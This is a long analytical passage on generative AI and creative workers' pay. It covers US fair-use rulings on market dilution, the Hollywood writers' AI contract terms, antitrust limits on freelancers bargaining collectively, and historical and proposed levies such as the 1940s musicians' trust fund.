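| Purpose and character | Favours the developer | Favours the developer |
| Nature of the work | Favours the authors | Favours the authors |
| Amount copied | Favours the developer | Favours the developer |
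| Effect on the market | Favours the developer, because this kind of competition does not count | Favours the developer, because the authors had no meaningful evidence of dilution |

Chhabria considered two other kinds of market harm before dilution. One was that readers might get the authors' books from Llama for free. But neither side's expert could make the model reproduce more than 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed for the purpose.

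The authors' other argument, and their main one, was that Meta had not paid for a licence. Chhabria rejected it as circular. If Meta would have paid $100 to use a book, its author has lost $100 only if the law required Meta to pay, which is what the court is trying to decide. The dilution argument is not circular, because a novelist loses a sale when a reader buys a generated romance instead of one of hers, whatever the law says about licences.

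Because Chhabria ruled for Meta, his remarks about how other authors could win were not necessary to the result, and other judges are free to ignore them. The ruling applied only to the 13 authors who sued.

### Missing evidence

The authors in *Kadrey* had barely mentioned dilution. They did not raise it in their complaint or in their own request for a ruling without a trial, though one of their experts briefly cited articles about AI-generated books "flooding Amazon". Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books, at least in the short term.

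Chhabria asked whether Llama itself could write such books, since the ones on Amazon might have come from other models. He also asked whether the generated books competed with these authors' books in particular, and how many sales they took. Someone who wants Silverman's memoir, for example, is unlikely to buy a generated gardening guide instead. He also asked how much worse off the authors were than they would have been if developers had not been able to copy their books.

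That last comparison matters because a developer could still build a text model from older books that are out of copyright and other text it may lawfully use. Suppose the novelist would sell 10,000 books a year if text models did not exist. With models trained on copyrighted books she sells 7,000, and with models trained only on other text she would sell 7,800. She has lost 3,000 sales to AI, but the copying of copyrighted books accounts for only 800 of them:

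| Text models on the market | Her annual sales | Sales lost to AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 |
| Trained without copyrighted books | 7,800 | 2,200 |
| Trained with copyrighted books | 7,000 | 3,000 |

Nobody knows the real figures, but Chhabria thought the difference would usually be significant, because there was plenty of evidence in *Kadrey* that books make models better at writing creatively and at length. The difference may shrink if developers find other ways to teach models to write well.

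He also expected dilution to vary widely between books. AI-generated biographies of Lyndon Johnson would probably not hurt sales of Robert Caro's famous one, but might take sales from lesser-known biographies. Romances, spy novels and gardening guides seemed more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them. News might be more vulnerable still, since readers mostly want it to be clear and accurate.

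Although a developer normally has to prove that its use is fair, the authors lost for lack of evidence because Meta had shown evidence that sales had not fallen and they had none to rebut it. Chhabria wrote that if they had offered any evidence of dilution that a jury could accept, he would have had to let a jury decide the market question.

### What Anthropic paid for

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, as compensation for pirated copies of books rather than for lost readers. Before it started buying books, the company had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate websites. It kept them in a permanent library, including some it had decided not to use for training. Alsup ruled that this was not fair use, because each pirated copy replaced one that Anthropic could have bought, and he ordered a trial on those copies alone.

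The company had good reason to avoid the trial. The settlement covers about 480,000 books. Statutory damages start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so a jury could have awarded from $360 million to $72 billion.

The settlement pays about $3,100 per book, before lawyers' fees and other costs. It covers far fewer books than the seven million copies because many files were duplicates and a book needed an ISBN or its Amazon equivalent, as well as a timely registration with the Copyright Office. The money goes to the rights holders, and for most trade books the default is an equal split between author and publisher. Under that split, the novelist would receive about $18,600 before fees and costs if all 12 of her romances qualified.

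An eligible author would get the same amount whether AI had taken all her readers or none. An author who had not registered the copyright in her books would get nothing, even if Anthropic had downloaded all of them.

Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut them up and scanned them. Alsup held that both the scanning and the training on the scans were fair use. If Anthropic had bought and scanned the books from the start, it would have owed the authors nothing under his ruling, even though Claude would compete with them just as much.

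### Westlaw's customers

On 29 September 2026, Ross Intelligence, a company that had trained an AI system on copied text, lost in a federal appeals court. Ross had built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

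Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court's decision, and link each one to the relevant passage. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, labelled by how well they answered it. Many of the questions were based on headnotes, and the passages with the top label were usually the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross used the memos to train its system to recognize which passages answer which questions.

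Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, upheld Thomson Reuters' victory on 2,243 headnotes. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

This gives authors some encouragement, because Ross's system never showed customers the headnotes, only passages from court decisions, which nobody owns. A developer can therefore lose on fair use even when its system's output copies nothing the plaintiff owns.

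But Ross was a much easier case than market dilution. Ross used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Westlaw, to help lawyers find the law. It advertised itself as an alternative at a similar price, and some law firms switched, so it was clear that Westlaw had lost customers to Ross. It is harder to tell who loses a sale when a reader picks a generated romance, because she might otherwise have bought any of thousands of novels, or none. A text model also has many uses that do not compete with novels, such as writing emails or computer code.

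Ross's system was also not generative, and headnotes are less creative than most books, as *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) noted before the appeal was heard. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, but lawyers expected others to test its reasoning there almost immediately. The ruling does not bind the courts in California or New York.

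### Fifty-six briefs in New York

The litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan will probably be the most important test so far. It brings together about a dozen cases, including suits by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times* that began in 2023. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide without a trial whether the training was fair use. Stein had not ruled by late November.

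The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the minimum of $750 per work, that would cost OpenAI and Microsoft $8.1 billion, although a court may count several articles from one publication as a single work. The authors want to sue on behalf of a class, but Stein has not yet approved it.

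Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, of which 29 supported the authors and publishers, 19 supported the companies and eight supported neither. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that at least 44 of them discussed market dilution. Kang works for Authors Alliance, which filed one of the briefs against the theory. The count of 44 shows how important both sides consider the theory, not how many briefs support it.

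Supporters of the theory argue from the purpose of copyright, which gives authors exclusive rights so that they can earn money from writing and will write more. A novelist who loses 3,000 sales to generated books has less reason to write another novel, just as she would if she lost them to piracy. Chhabria argued that a generated romance novel replaces a human-written one when someone buys it instead, even if the two share no sentences.

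They also argue that the competition is unfair because the developer used the authors' own writing to create it. In the 1990s, the games company Accolade copied code from Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. An appeals court did not count the resulting competition against Accolade, which had copied the code only to learn technical requirements that copyright does not protect. Text models, by contrast, learn from authors' choice and order of words, which copyright does protect. Developers would have less reason to want books if their models did not benefit from those choices.

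A ruling for the authors would not necessarily stop AI development. Chhabria called Meta's warnings about this "nonsense", because a developer that loses on fair use can usually pay for a licence. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, and it expected generative AI to bring in at least $460 billion over ten years.

Several briefs offer evidence that the threat is real. The Association of American Publishers warned that publishers could lose income and visibility in a flood of generated books. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre fiction writers would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the company's models improved. The quotation shows that someone at OpenAI expected competition with novelists, but it does not show how many sales novelists have lost.

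Opponents reply that copyright has never protected authors from books that do not copy theirs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, gives the example of Julia Quinn, author of the *Bridgerton* novels. If readers prefer other romances written with the help of AI, and those books do not infringe her copyright, she has no right to keep them off the market. On this view, many lawful competitors cause no more legal injury than one does, much as a town's schoolmaster in 1410 had no claim however many pupils he lost.

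They also think the theory would protect things that copyright deliberately leaves free. Nobody owns the idea of a duke who falls in love with a governess. But if generated stories about dukes and governesses count as harm to an earlier novel, its author gains some control over the idea through the fourth factor. She could make the developer of the writing tool pay, even though she could not sue the people who publish the stories.

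Authors Alliance adds that such a rule would also apply outside AI. Suppose a scholar copies 10,000 novels into a database, works out what the most popular plots have in common, and publishes a guide that helps thousands of people write better romances. Those romances would compete with the novels she copied, so dilution would count against her too. Chhabria answers that harm on this scale would usually be too small to matter, and that no earlier technology could produce millions of competing works. Judges would still have to decide how much competition is too much.

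Much of the disagreement is about how the copying must cause the loss. Alsup and Authors Alliance think the fourth factor covers losses caused by readers getting a substitute for the author's own expression. Chhabria thinks it is enough that copying the author's expression helped the developer build a better competitor. His view fits the broad wording of the fourth factor more easily, but the other view fits better with the rest of copyright law, which would let a human write the same competing book.

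Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, takes a position between them on dilution, though he thinks training is strongly transformative. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he calls individual rights "a poor fit" for the "speculative collective harms" described as dilution, but accepts that indirect substitution for an author's expression might count in some circumstances. He also cites research by Zheng Dai and David Gifford on how often the output of image generators cannot be attributed to particular training pictures. If the same is true of text, authors cannot easily show that a generated novel draws on their work.

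Stein could also rule for the authors without accepting dilution. In 1994 the appeals court whose decisions he must follow ruled against Texaco, an oil company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted the lost licence fees as market harm because publishers already had a workable way to sell such licences. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that a strong market for AI training licences now exists too. Sag replies that companies sign many of these deals to get access to material or avoid lawsuits, so the deals do not prove that a wider market exists.

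If Stein sides with the Copyright Alliance, the harm he recognises will be the fee that OpenAI did not pay. A developer that paid the fee would owe nothing more, however many readers the authors lost to its models.

### Generated prose and new books on Amazon

Two studies that appeared after the *Kadrey* ruling provide some of the evidence Chhabria wanted, but neither measures how many sales human authors have lost.

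Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon tested whether copying an author's books helps a model compete with human writers. In their 2025 experiment, graduates and students of leading American writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. AI models did the same. Then 159 trained writers and ordinary readers compared the passages without knowing which ones AI had written.

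When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while ordinary readers were divided. The researchers then trained a version of ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors. After this, the trained writers preferred the AI passages, by a wide margin for how well they matched the author's style and by a smaller one for quality. Ordinary readers' preferences also shifted towards the AI passages. The extra training and the text it produced cost a median of $81 per author.

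This is good evidence that copyrighted books can make a model's writing more attractive to readers. But the human passages were imitations, so the experiment does not show that readers prefer AI to the original authors. Readers also did not have to read or pay for a whole novel. The researchers trained the model on one author at a time, whereas the lawsuits are mostly about general models trained on millions of works. The strongest result was for style, which copyright does not clearly protect, so the passages readers liked best might not infringe anyone's rights.

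Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled after text models became widely available. The average new book was worse by their measure, but some moderately popular books were better than their equivalents from earlier years. Readers may therefore have gained something from the increase, even though many of the new books are of little interest to them.

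The number of new books is a poor measure of lost sales. Suppose 1,000 human-written romances sell 1,000 copies each, or one million in total, and then 2,000 generated ones appear, tripling the number of titles. If every sale of a generated book replaces a sale of a human-written one, human authors lose 2% of their sales when the generated books sell ten copies each, and half when they sell 250 each. Similarly, AI music accounts for a far larger share of uploads to Deezer than of streams.

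An author who wanted to use these studies in court would still need sales figures for books like hers. She could use difference-in-differences to compare changes in sales between genres with many generated books, such as romance, and genres with few, such as memoir. Even then, she would have to estimate how much of the damage came from training on copyrighted books and how much would have happened without it.

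### The next Agatha Christie

Chhabria thought that generated books would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie's novels, but might stop "the next Agatha Christie" from being noticed or earning enough to keep writing. His example shows that even a successful dilution claim would often not help the people who lose work, because the money would go to authors whose books were copied.

The owners of Christie's copyrights can sue if a developer copies her novels, most of which are still protected in the United States. But arguing dilution might not defeat a fair use defence, because they would have little market harm to show. A new crime writer could suffer a great deal of harm but have no copyright that covers it. If she has not published anything, no developer has copied her work. If she has written one novel that nobody noticed, her claim covers only that book, not the later ones she might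 have written.

The theory works best for people between these two, such as the novelist with 12 romances. She owns books that developers have copied, and generated books could plausibly take her readers. But if she also earns $15,000 a year writing product descriptions and her clients switch to a chatbot, the theory does not cover that loss. The fourth factor concerns the market for the works a developer copied, not her chances of getting another commission.

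Winning might not bring back her readers either. If the developer buys a licence, it can keep selling the same model, and generated romances will keep appearing. If it refuses to pay and trains a new model without copyrighted books, her annual sales in the earlier example rise from 7,000 to 7,800, still 2,200 fewer than before AI. She has no copyright claim for those lost sales, because the developer did not copy her work to train the new model.

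## The Hollywood writers' agreements and the freelancers they leave out

A union contract can protect writers' pay even when they don't own what they write. American film and television writers usually work as employees, so the studio is the legal author of their scripts and owns the copyright. If an AI developer copies a script, any copyright claim normally belongs to the studio. But the writers can bargain together over how the studio uses AI, and can strike until it agrees to their terms.

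The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents Hollywood writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023, after the studios rejected its AI proposal and offered only annual meetings about new technology. The guild and the studios reached a tentative deal on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The writers went back to work three days later, after what Abramovitch, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, calls a "historic 148-day-long strike".

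### What the writers won in 2023

Under Article 72 of the contract (WGA, 2023), an AI program is not a writer, so it cannot receive a writing credit. Nothing it produces counts as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, outlines and similar work.

A studio may still give a writer AI-generated text to work from, but it must tell her that the text is AI-generated. The text cannot count as "assigned material", which would lower her fee, or as "source material", which could reduce her credit. Working from it also cannot disqualify her from "separated rights", such as payments for sequels, which normally go to the writer who originated a story.

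A studio cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though it can require her to use a plagiarism checker. She may choose to write with a chatbot if the studio consents, and the result then counts as her own work. The studios also agreed to meet with the guild at least twice a year, if it asked, to discuss how they were using AI.

LRI Online's *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), from a labour-relations consultancy, argues that these terms protect studios as much as writers. For example, a studio can stop a writer from using AI if that might weaken its copyright in the script. American copyright law does not protect text that has no human author, so the studios had their own reasons to keep people writing, which probably made the terms easier to win.

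### A rewriting job

Suppose a studio uses AI to generate a complete screenplay for a film costing at least $5 million, then hires a writer to rewrite it. The minimum fee for an ordinary rewrite is $46,152 until May 2027, according to the *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) from the AMPTP, the alliance that bargains for the studios.

Because the AI draft does not count, the studio must pay her as the first writer. She gets at least $103,822 for a screenplay, plus $23,077 because she had no assigned material, for a total of $126,899. The clause is therefore worth $80,747 to her. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise her script, he gets the ordinary rewriting fee, because a person wrote the draft he starts from.

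| Who wrote the first draft | First writer hired | Second writer hired | Total minimum fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first writer | $126,899 | $46,152 | $173,051 |
| AI, without the clause | $46,152 | $46,152 | $92,304 |
| AI, with the clause | $126,899 | $46,152 | $173,051 |

Under the clause, the studio saves nothing in minimum fees by generating a draft. It also pays 16.25% of each fee into the writers' health fund, so the fund gets about $13,100 more than it would without the clause.

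A similar rule would help the magazine's illustrators. If the editor generated a picture of a teapot and hired an illustrator to repair it, she would owe the full £200 fee for a drawing made from scratch, instead of £40. She would then have little reason to generate the picture first, unless she could use it without repairs.

The clause has limits even for screenwriters. It guarantees only the minimum fee, so a studio could offer an established writer $300,000 instead of her usual $400,000 because an AI draft already exists. It also covers only AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. A studio that bought the film rights to a generated novel already on sale might not have to follow the clause, although the studios promised not to publish AI text to get around it.

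### What the contract left open

Article 72 sets the pay for a writing job but does not require a studio to hire any writers. If a studio used to hire three writers in turn and now generates early drafts with AI and hires only one, the other two lose at least $92,304 between them.

Other parts of the contract do protect some jobs. One sets minimum staffing for writers' rooms, where a series' writers plan its episodes, but it helps only after a company has ordered a series. In its annotated copy of the contract, the Los Angeles Times (2023) described this minimum as a hard-fought victory.

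The contract also did not settle whether AI could be trained on writers' scripts. August, a member of the guild's negotiating committee, wrote during the strike in *My history with AI* (2023) that the guild wanted to keep scripts from being fed into programs that would generate new versions. In the final text, both sides kept whatever legal rights they already had. A writer who has retained certain rights in her script can still argue that training on it requires her permission.

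In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney and Netflix, urging them to stop AI developers from taking writers' work. It had to ask because the companies owned most of the copyrights.

### The 2026 renewal

Writers and studios finished the next round much faster, agreeing to a four-year contract after three weeks of talks, according to TheWrap's *WGA, AMPTP Make Tentative Agreement Official*. The contract runs until May 2030 and keeps the 2023 AI terms.

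The main addition, in the text published by the WGA (2026), requires a studio to notify the guild if it sells an AI developer a licence to train on writers' scripts. If the guild asks, the studio must also meet it to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The rule covers only licences to unaffiliated companies for public, commercial systems, so a studio that trains a private model on its own scripts does not have to notify the guild.

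The writers did not win a right to be paid for AI licences. People with knowledge of the talks said the studios did not want to set any compensation for these licences in this contract, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. When a studio licenses a film to television, the credited writers receive 1.2% of the distributor's receipts, according to the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). At that rate, a $10 million AI licence would bring writers $120,000, but under the new clause the studio could discuss the licence with the guild and still pay the writers nothing.

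Health insurance mattered more in these talks than AI. According to the WGA's summary of the deal, medical costs had risen quickly while writers had fewer jobs, which strained their health fund. The companies agreed to contribute a projected $280 million more over four years. When a writing job disappears for any reason, the fund loses the contributions the studio would have made on it, and the loss is spread among writers who still have work, as it is in a streaming royalty pool.

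Actors also worry that studios will copy their faces or voices. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, held its own strike in 2023 and won rules requiring consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of a performer. Those rules do not cover a generated character who resembles nobody in particular. If a studio uses such a character in place of hiring an actor, the 2023 contract requires it only to notify the union and bargain over payment.

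More than 91% of voting members approved SAG-AFTRA's next contract, according to Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. They voted on the whole contract, so the result is weak evidence of what actors thought of the AI terms. The law firm Jackson Lewis says AI bargaining has moved from basic protections to fuller rules on use, consent, pay and oversight. By October, many members were struggling to pay their dues and qualify for health cover as jobs declined, according to Fuster (2026), in *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance*.

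### Enforcement

There is little public evidence about whether studios follow the writers' AI terms (Article 72). In mid-November 2026, WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the guild's letters, court briefs and support for new laws, but no case of the guild enforcing those terms against a studio. Studios may be complying, or the guild may have settled disputes privately.

The disclosure rule is especially hard to enforce. If a producer copies a chatbot's outline into an email and presents it as his own idea, the writer may not find out and could lose the higher fee. The guild asks members to report any AI they encounter at work. After members approved the 2026 contract, Tom Fontana, president of the guild's eastern branch, said in a statement published by WGA West that the unions would now turn to "the core work of enforcing" it.

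### Fewer series, fewer writers

Writers lost many jobs soon after the strike, but AI was probably not the main reason. In its *Writer Employment Snapshot*, the WGA counted 3,138 television writing jobs in the 2022–23 season and 1,819 in the next, a fall of 42%. The number of series fell from 362 to 228.

If each series had kept the earlier average of 8.7 writers, the fall in the number of series would have removed about 1,160 jobs, or 88% of the 1,319 actually lost. The average also fell to about eight writers per series, which could reflect shorter seasons, smaller budgets or some use of AI.

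Jobs for junior writers, whom AI might be expected to replace first, fell by 46%, compared with 40% for the most senior writers, but junior writers' share of all jobs slipped only from 26% to 25%. The guild blamed the job losses on the decline of cable television, cuts in streaming series and the studios' slowness to settle the strike, and did not mention AI.

The film figures look more like displacement. The guild's contract covered 198 films released in 2022 and 197 in 2024, yet 15% fewer screenwriters worked in the first nine months of 2024 than in the same period of 2022. Screenwriters' total earnings fell by only 6%, so average earnings among those who worked rose by about 10%. This could happen if AI took the small rewriting jobs. But films usually come out long after their writers have finished, so the number of 2024 releases is a poor measure of how many scripts studios commissioned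 that year. If studios commissioned fewer, screenwriters would have had less work even without AI.

By 2025, 27% fewer members of WGA West reported any earnings than at the peak three years earlier, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, a summary of a Deadline report. AI had improved a great deal by then, but how much of this later loss it caused is unknown. Politano had the same difficulty isolating AI's effect across the creative industries.

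In July 2026 the guild sued to stop Paramount's $111 billion merger with Warner Bros., arguing that the combined company could hire fewer writers and pay them less, according to Bode (2026), in *writers guild*. The suit relied on competition law, which is also the main legal obstacle for freelancers who want a contract like the guild's.

### Playwrights and price-fixing

American competition law forbids competitors to agree on prices but exempts unions of employees. Most illustrators and novelists are independent contractors, whom the law regards as small businesses. If ten illustrators in New York agreed not to draw for less than $200, a court could treat them like ten petrol stations that had fixed the price of fuel. A magazine that paid too much as a result could sue for three times its loss.

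Musicians can bargain through a union when a company employs them to play, as they did after the recording strike of 1942, but a singer who uploads her own songs generally cannot.

In *Ring v. Spina* (1945), a federal appeals court refused to apply the union exemption from antitrust law to a minimum contract that American playwrights had negotiated with theatre producers. The playwrights were not the producers' employees, because they kept the copyright in their plays and licensed them. Screenwriters, who give up their copyright, can bargain over minimum fees, but playwrights risk breaking the law if they do so.

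The Supreme Court took a similarly strict view in 1990. About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C. had refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised their fees. The court ruled that their refusal was illegal price-fixing, even though the lawyers said better pay would help their clients.

The law may be loosening. In 2022 another appeals court let jockeys in Puerto Rico use the exemption after they refused to race for the pay offered. They were independent contractors, but the court gave more weight to the fact that they were selling their labour rather than goods. An illustrator who draws to order could make the same argument, but it would be weaker for someone selling finished pictures through a stock-image site. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a similar view by three votes to two, but its policy does not bind the courts, and a later commission can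 change it.

Even if the illustrators could legally bargain together, the magazine could ignore them, because the federal law that makes employers negotiate with unions does not cover independent contractors.

### The European guidelines

European law used to be almost as strict. In 2014 the European Union's highest court considered an agreement that set minimum fees for freelance musicians who stood in for absent members of Dutch orchestras. It held that competition law allowed the agreement only if the musicians were employees in all but name.

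The European Commission went further in its September 2022 guidelines on the "solo self-employed", people who have no employment contract and depend mainly on their own labour. Under the guidelines, they may bargain collectively over pay and conditions if their position is comparable to that of employees. Those who qualify include people who earn at least half their work income from one customer, do the same tasks alongside a customer's employees, or work through a digital labour platform.

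Other solo workers remain subject to competition law, but the Commission said it would not act against their agreements with customers that have at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover. It will also not act against certain agreements by authors and performers under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which entitles them to appropriate and proportionate pay.

Suppose the magazine were in Brussels and had 12 staff. Each illustrator earns only 5% of her income from it, so she does not depend on it as an employee would. But the magazine is large enough that the Commission would not act against the illustrators for negotiating a £200 minimum and a rule on AI drafts. In New York, the same agreement might lead to a lawsuit.

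The guidelines protect negotiations with customers, but not a price list that freelancers draw up among themselves and impose on everyone. They do not require customers to negotiate, and they do not apply in Britain. They also do not bind national courts, so an agreement that the Commission tolerates could still face a legal challenge.

### Insiders and outsiders

A union contract may protect people who already have work in ways that hurt those who don't. If a guild writer costs $126,899 and someone outside the contract would clean up an AI draft for $20,000, a producer has a reason to hire the outsider or to make the film abroad.

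The price difference is only about 2% of a $5 million budget. Some governments refund a fifth or more of what a film spends locally, which is a much stronger reason to move. As part of the directors' 2026 deal, studio executives agreed to lobby for a federal tax credit (Fuster, 2026, *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*). The writers' AI clause by itself is unlikely to drive many films overseas, though a studio might count it among other costs.

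There is better evidence that the contract favours insiders within the guild. To keep the health fund solvent, the guild agreed to raise the earnings a writer needs for coverage to $53,773 from July 2027. Writers can save up points that extend their coverage between jobs. They now get the first point each year by qualifying for coverage, but from January 2027 they will have to earn $200,000 to get it. Writers with little work will find it harder to stay insured, although they might have lost their coverage anyway if the fund had run out of money.

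Minimum fees matter most to newcomers, because someone selling her first script may have no other protection against a low offer, while a famous screenwriter can ask for several times the minimum. The guild is also trying to bring in outsiders. In November 2025, dozens of editors, graphic artists and writers who make YouTube videos for Lunar X asked the company to recognise their unions, according to WGA West's *Press Room* (2025).

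Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the writers' deal would be "a model for a lot of other content-creation industries". The deal is easiest to copy where a few large companies buy most of the work and still need people to do it. The guild can bargain with most of Hollywood through one alliance of studios, but illustrators sell to thousands of magazines, publishers and small businesses. Novelists could ask their publishers not to publish generated books, but other people could still upload such books to Amazon.

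## Paying a profession through a levy, from the 1942 recording ban to AI proposals

Illustrators who sell to thousands of customers cannot bargain with each of them, but a government could charge the companies that sell image generators and give the money to illustrators. This would be a levy, a charge on a product or service whose proceeds go to a group of creators rather than to the owner of a particular copied work. American musicians won something similar by striking in the 1940s, after records and sound films had taken much of their live work.

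### The recording ban

Sound films put cinema orchestras out of work in the late 1920s, and radio stations increasingly played records instead of hiring bands. The Copyright Act of 1909 gave composers a right over recordings of their music but gave musicians none, according to a history of its origins by the Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), which grew out of the 1942 recording ban. Even with such a right, a cinema violinist who had never made a record would have had nothing to claim for.

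James Petrillo, who became president of the American Federation of Musicians in 1940, was convinced that records had taken up to 60% of live music jobs, according to DownBeat (2024). That figure was not a measurement, and he would have had trouble separating the effect of records from that of the Depression. At midnight on 31 July 1942, the union's members stopped making records for sale, but they kept playing concerts and live radio shows.

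The record companies had stockpiled recordings, and they tried without success to replace the strikers with musicians in Cuba and Mexico. Decca settled in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor did not settle until late 1944, after Petrillo had rejected President Roosevelt's appeal to end the strike.

The musicians won because the record companies needed a steady supply of new performances. Illustrators have much less power over AI developers. If every illustrator stopped work, developers might find it harder to improve their next models, but magazine editors could still generate illustrations with the existing ones.

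### A cent in every dollar

Under the settlements, each company paid the union a royalty on every record union members had played on. Gignoux (1959), in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum*, a ruling on the fund's legality, put the royalty at about 1% of the suggested retail price, or half a cent on a 50-cent record. The Music Performance Trust Fund's history gives 2.5% of gross sales. Gignoux's figure is probably more reliable because he was a judge working from trial evidence.

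The union collected about $4.5 million and spent almost all of it between 1947 and 1949. It divided the money among some 700 local branches according to their number of members, which used it to hire musicians for free public concerts. The American Federation of Musicians says this made the fund the largest employer of live musicians in the world.

The fund paid musicians for belonging to the profession that records had displaced, and those who had played on a hit record did not get a larger share. A trumpeter in Ohio who had never entered a recording studio could be hired for a concert in the park with money that might come from sales of a Bing Crosby record. He had to play to be paid, so the fund created new work and did not simply compensate musicians for the work they had lost.

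### The Taft-Hartley Act

In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which made it a crime for employers to pay a union that represented their workers, with a few exceptions such as jointly run welfare funds. Congress was worried about union leaders, such as Petrillo, who controlled large funds and did not have to account for them. The record companies stopped paying into his fund at the end of the year, and on 1 January 1948 the musicians stopped recording again.

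The second strike lasted until December. The union and the companies ended it by moving the money out of the union's hands:

| | Fund of 1943–47 | Fund from 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | Record companies | Record companies |
| Who controlled the money | The union | An independent trustee |
| Who chose the person in charge | The union's members | The companies, and later the US Secretary of Labor |
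| What the money bought | Free public concerts | Free public concerts |
| Who could play | Musicians hired through union branches | Any instrumental musician, at union rates |

The companies chose Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer who had negotiated against the union on behalf of radio stations. They also sent the plan to Senator Robert Taft, co-sponsor of the Taft-Hartley Act, who replied that it broke neither the letter nor the spirit of his law. Shareholders of four record companies sued anyway, arguing that Rosenbaum was the union's agent. Judge Gignoux ruled against them in 1959.

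His ruling contains unusually good figures on how such a fund works. In about ten years the companies paid in more than $23 million. Rosenbaum had paid out nearly $16 million of it, in over 1.35 million payments for 147,000 performances. He had spent another $1.3 million on administration, or about $8 for every $100 that reached musicians.

The average payment was about $12, so someone who played one of these concerts every month would have made around $140 a year. That was welcome extra money, but it could not replace a job in a cinema orchestra.

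The fund was also less open than its rules suggest. Rosenbaum could not run an office in each of more than 600 areas, and the Red Cross, the Rotary Clubs and other organisations declined to find projects for him, so he relied on recommendations from the union's branches. By June 1958, musicians outside the union had received $288,146, less than 2% of the total.

### Who deserved the royalty

Musicians disagreed about whether the money went to the right people. *Another take on James Petrillo* (2016), published by the union's New York branch, Local 802 AFM, argues that the great majority of recipients earned their living outside music. It adds that members in the big cities widely believed Petrillo was using the fund to buy votes for his re-election. Meanwhile, recording musicians had been on strike for about a third of the decade.

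Petrillo could have replied that many recipients had other jobs because records had left them too little work as musicians. A part-time trumpeter in 1948 might have played full-time in 1928, or he might always have had another job and played at weekends for pleasure. The fund did not try to distinguish between these cases and had no way to do so.

The conflict worsened in the 1950s, when Petrillo directed more of the recording industry's money to the fund. Studio musicians in Los Angeles thought of that money as their pay and were no longer willing to give up so much of it. In 1958 a group of them formed a rival union. From 1964 the record companies paid part of the money into a separate fund for musicians who had played on recordings. The principle of paying the whole profession survives in the Music Performance Trust Fund, which still pays for free concerts, but the union's later funds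 mostly pay people for particular recordings or film scores.

### Blank tapes

European countries took a different approach to collective payment. In 1965 Germany began charging manufacturers of tape recorders because people were using them to copy music at home. Many countries now have such private-copying levies on products ranging from blank discs to phones. Manufacturers pay the levies to collecting societies.

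These levies address some of the same problems that AI displacement raises. Nobody knows who copied which song, and each copy does too little harm to be worth a lawsuit. In a 2010 case about a Spanish seller of blank discs, the EU's highest court accepted both as reasons to charge equipment suppliers instead of the people who make the copies.

A levy does not have to pay each creator in cash. Austrian law required a collecting society to give half of its levy income to social and cultural institutions, and in 2013 the court rejected Amazon's argument that this released the company from paying. It held that indirect payment was lawful as long as the institutions actually benefited the people entitled to the money and did not discriminate against foreigners.

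The legal basis for the levy is still copying. A songwriter is entitled to a share because people copy songs, and the levy makes up for royalties she might otherwise have received. A levy for displaced illustrators would need another basis, because the generated picture of a teapot copies nothing.

### Senftleben's levy on output

Martin Senftleben, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, has made the most detailed proposal for such a levy. He set out the idea in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* (Senftleben, 2023) and drafted a rule in a later article. Under the rule, the provider of a generative AI system would have to pay whenever the system's output could substitute for a human author's work. The money would go to the social and cultural funds of collecting societies, to support human writing and art.

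In *Win-Win*, Senftleben (2025) suggests applying the levy to any AI system that can produce things copyright would protect if a person had made them. Nobody would have to prove that a particular picture had replaced a particular commission. A picture of a teapot or a short story would qualify, so the levy would cover nearly every general-purpose chatbot, even if most of its customers used it for emails.

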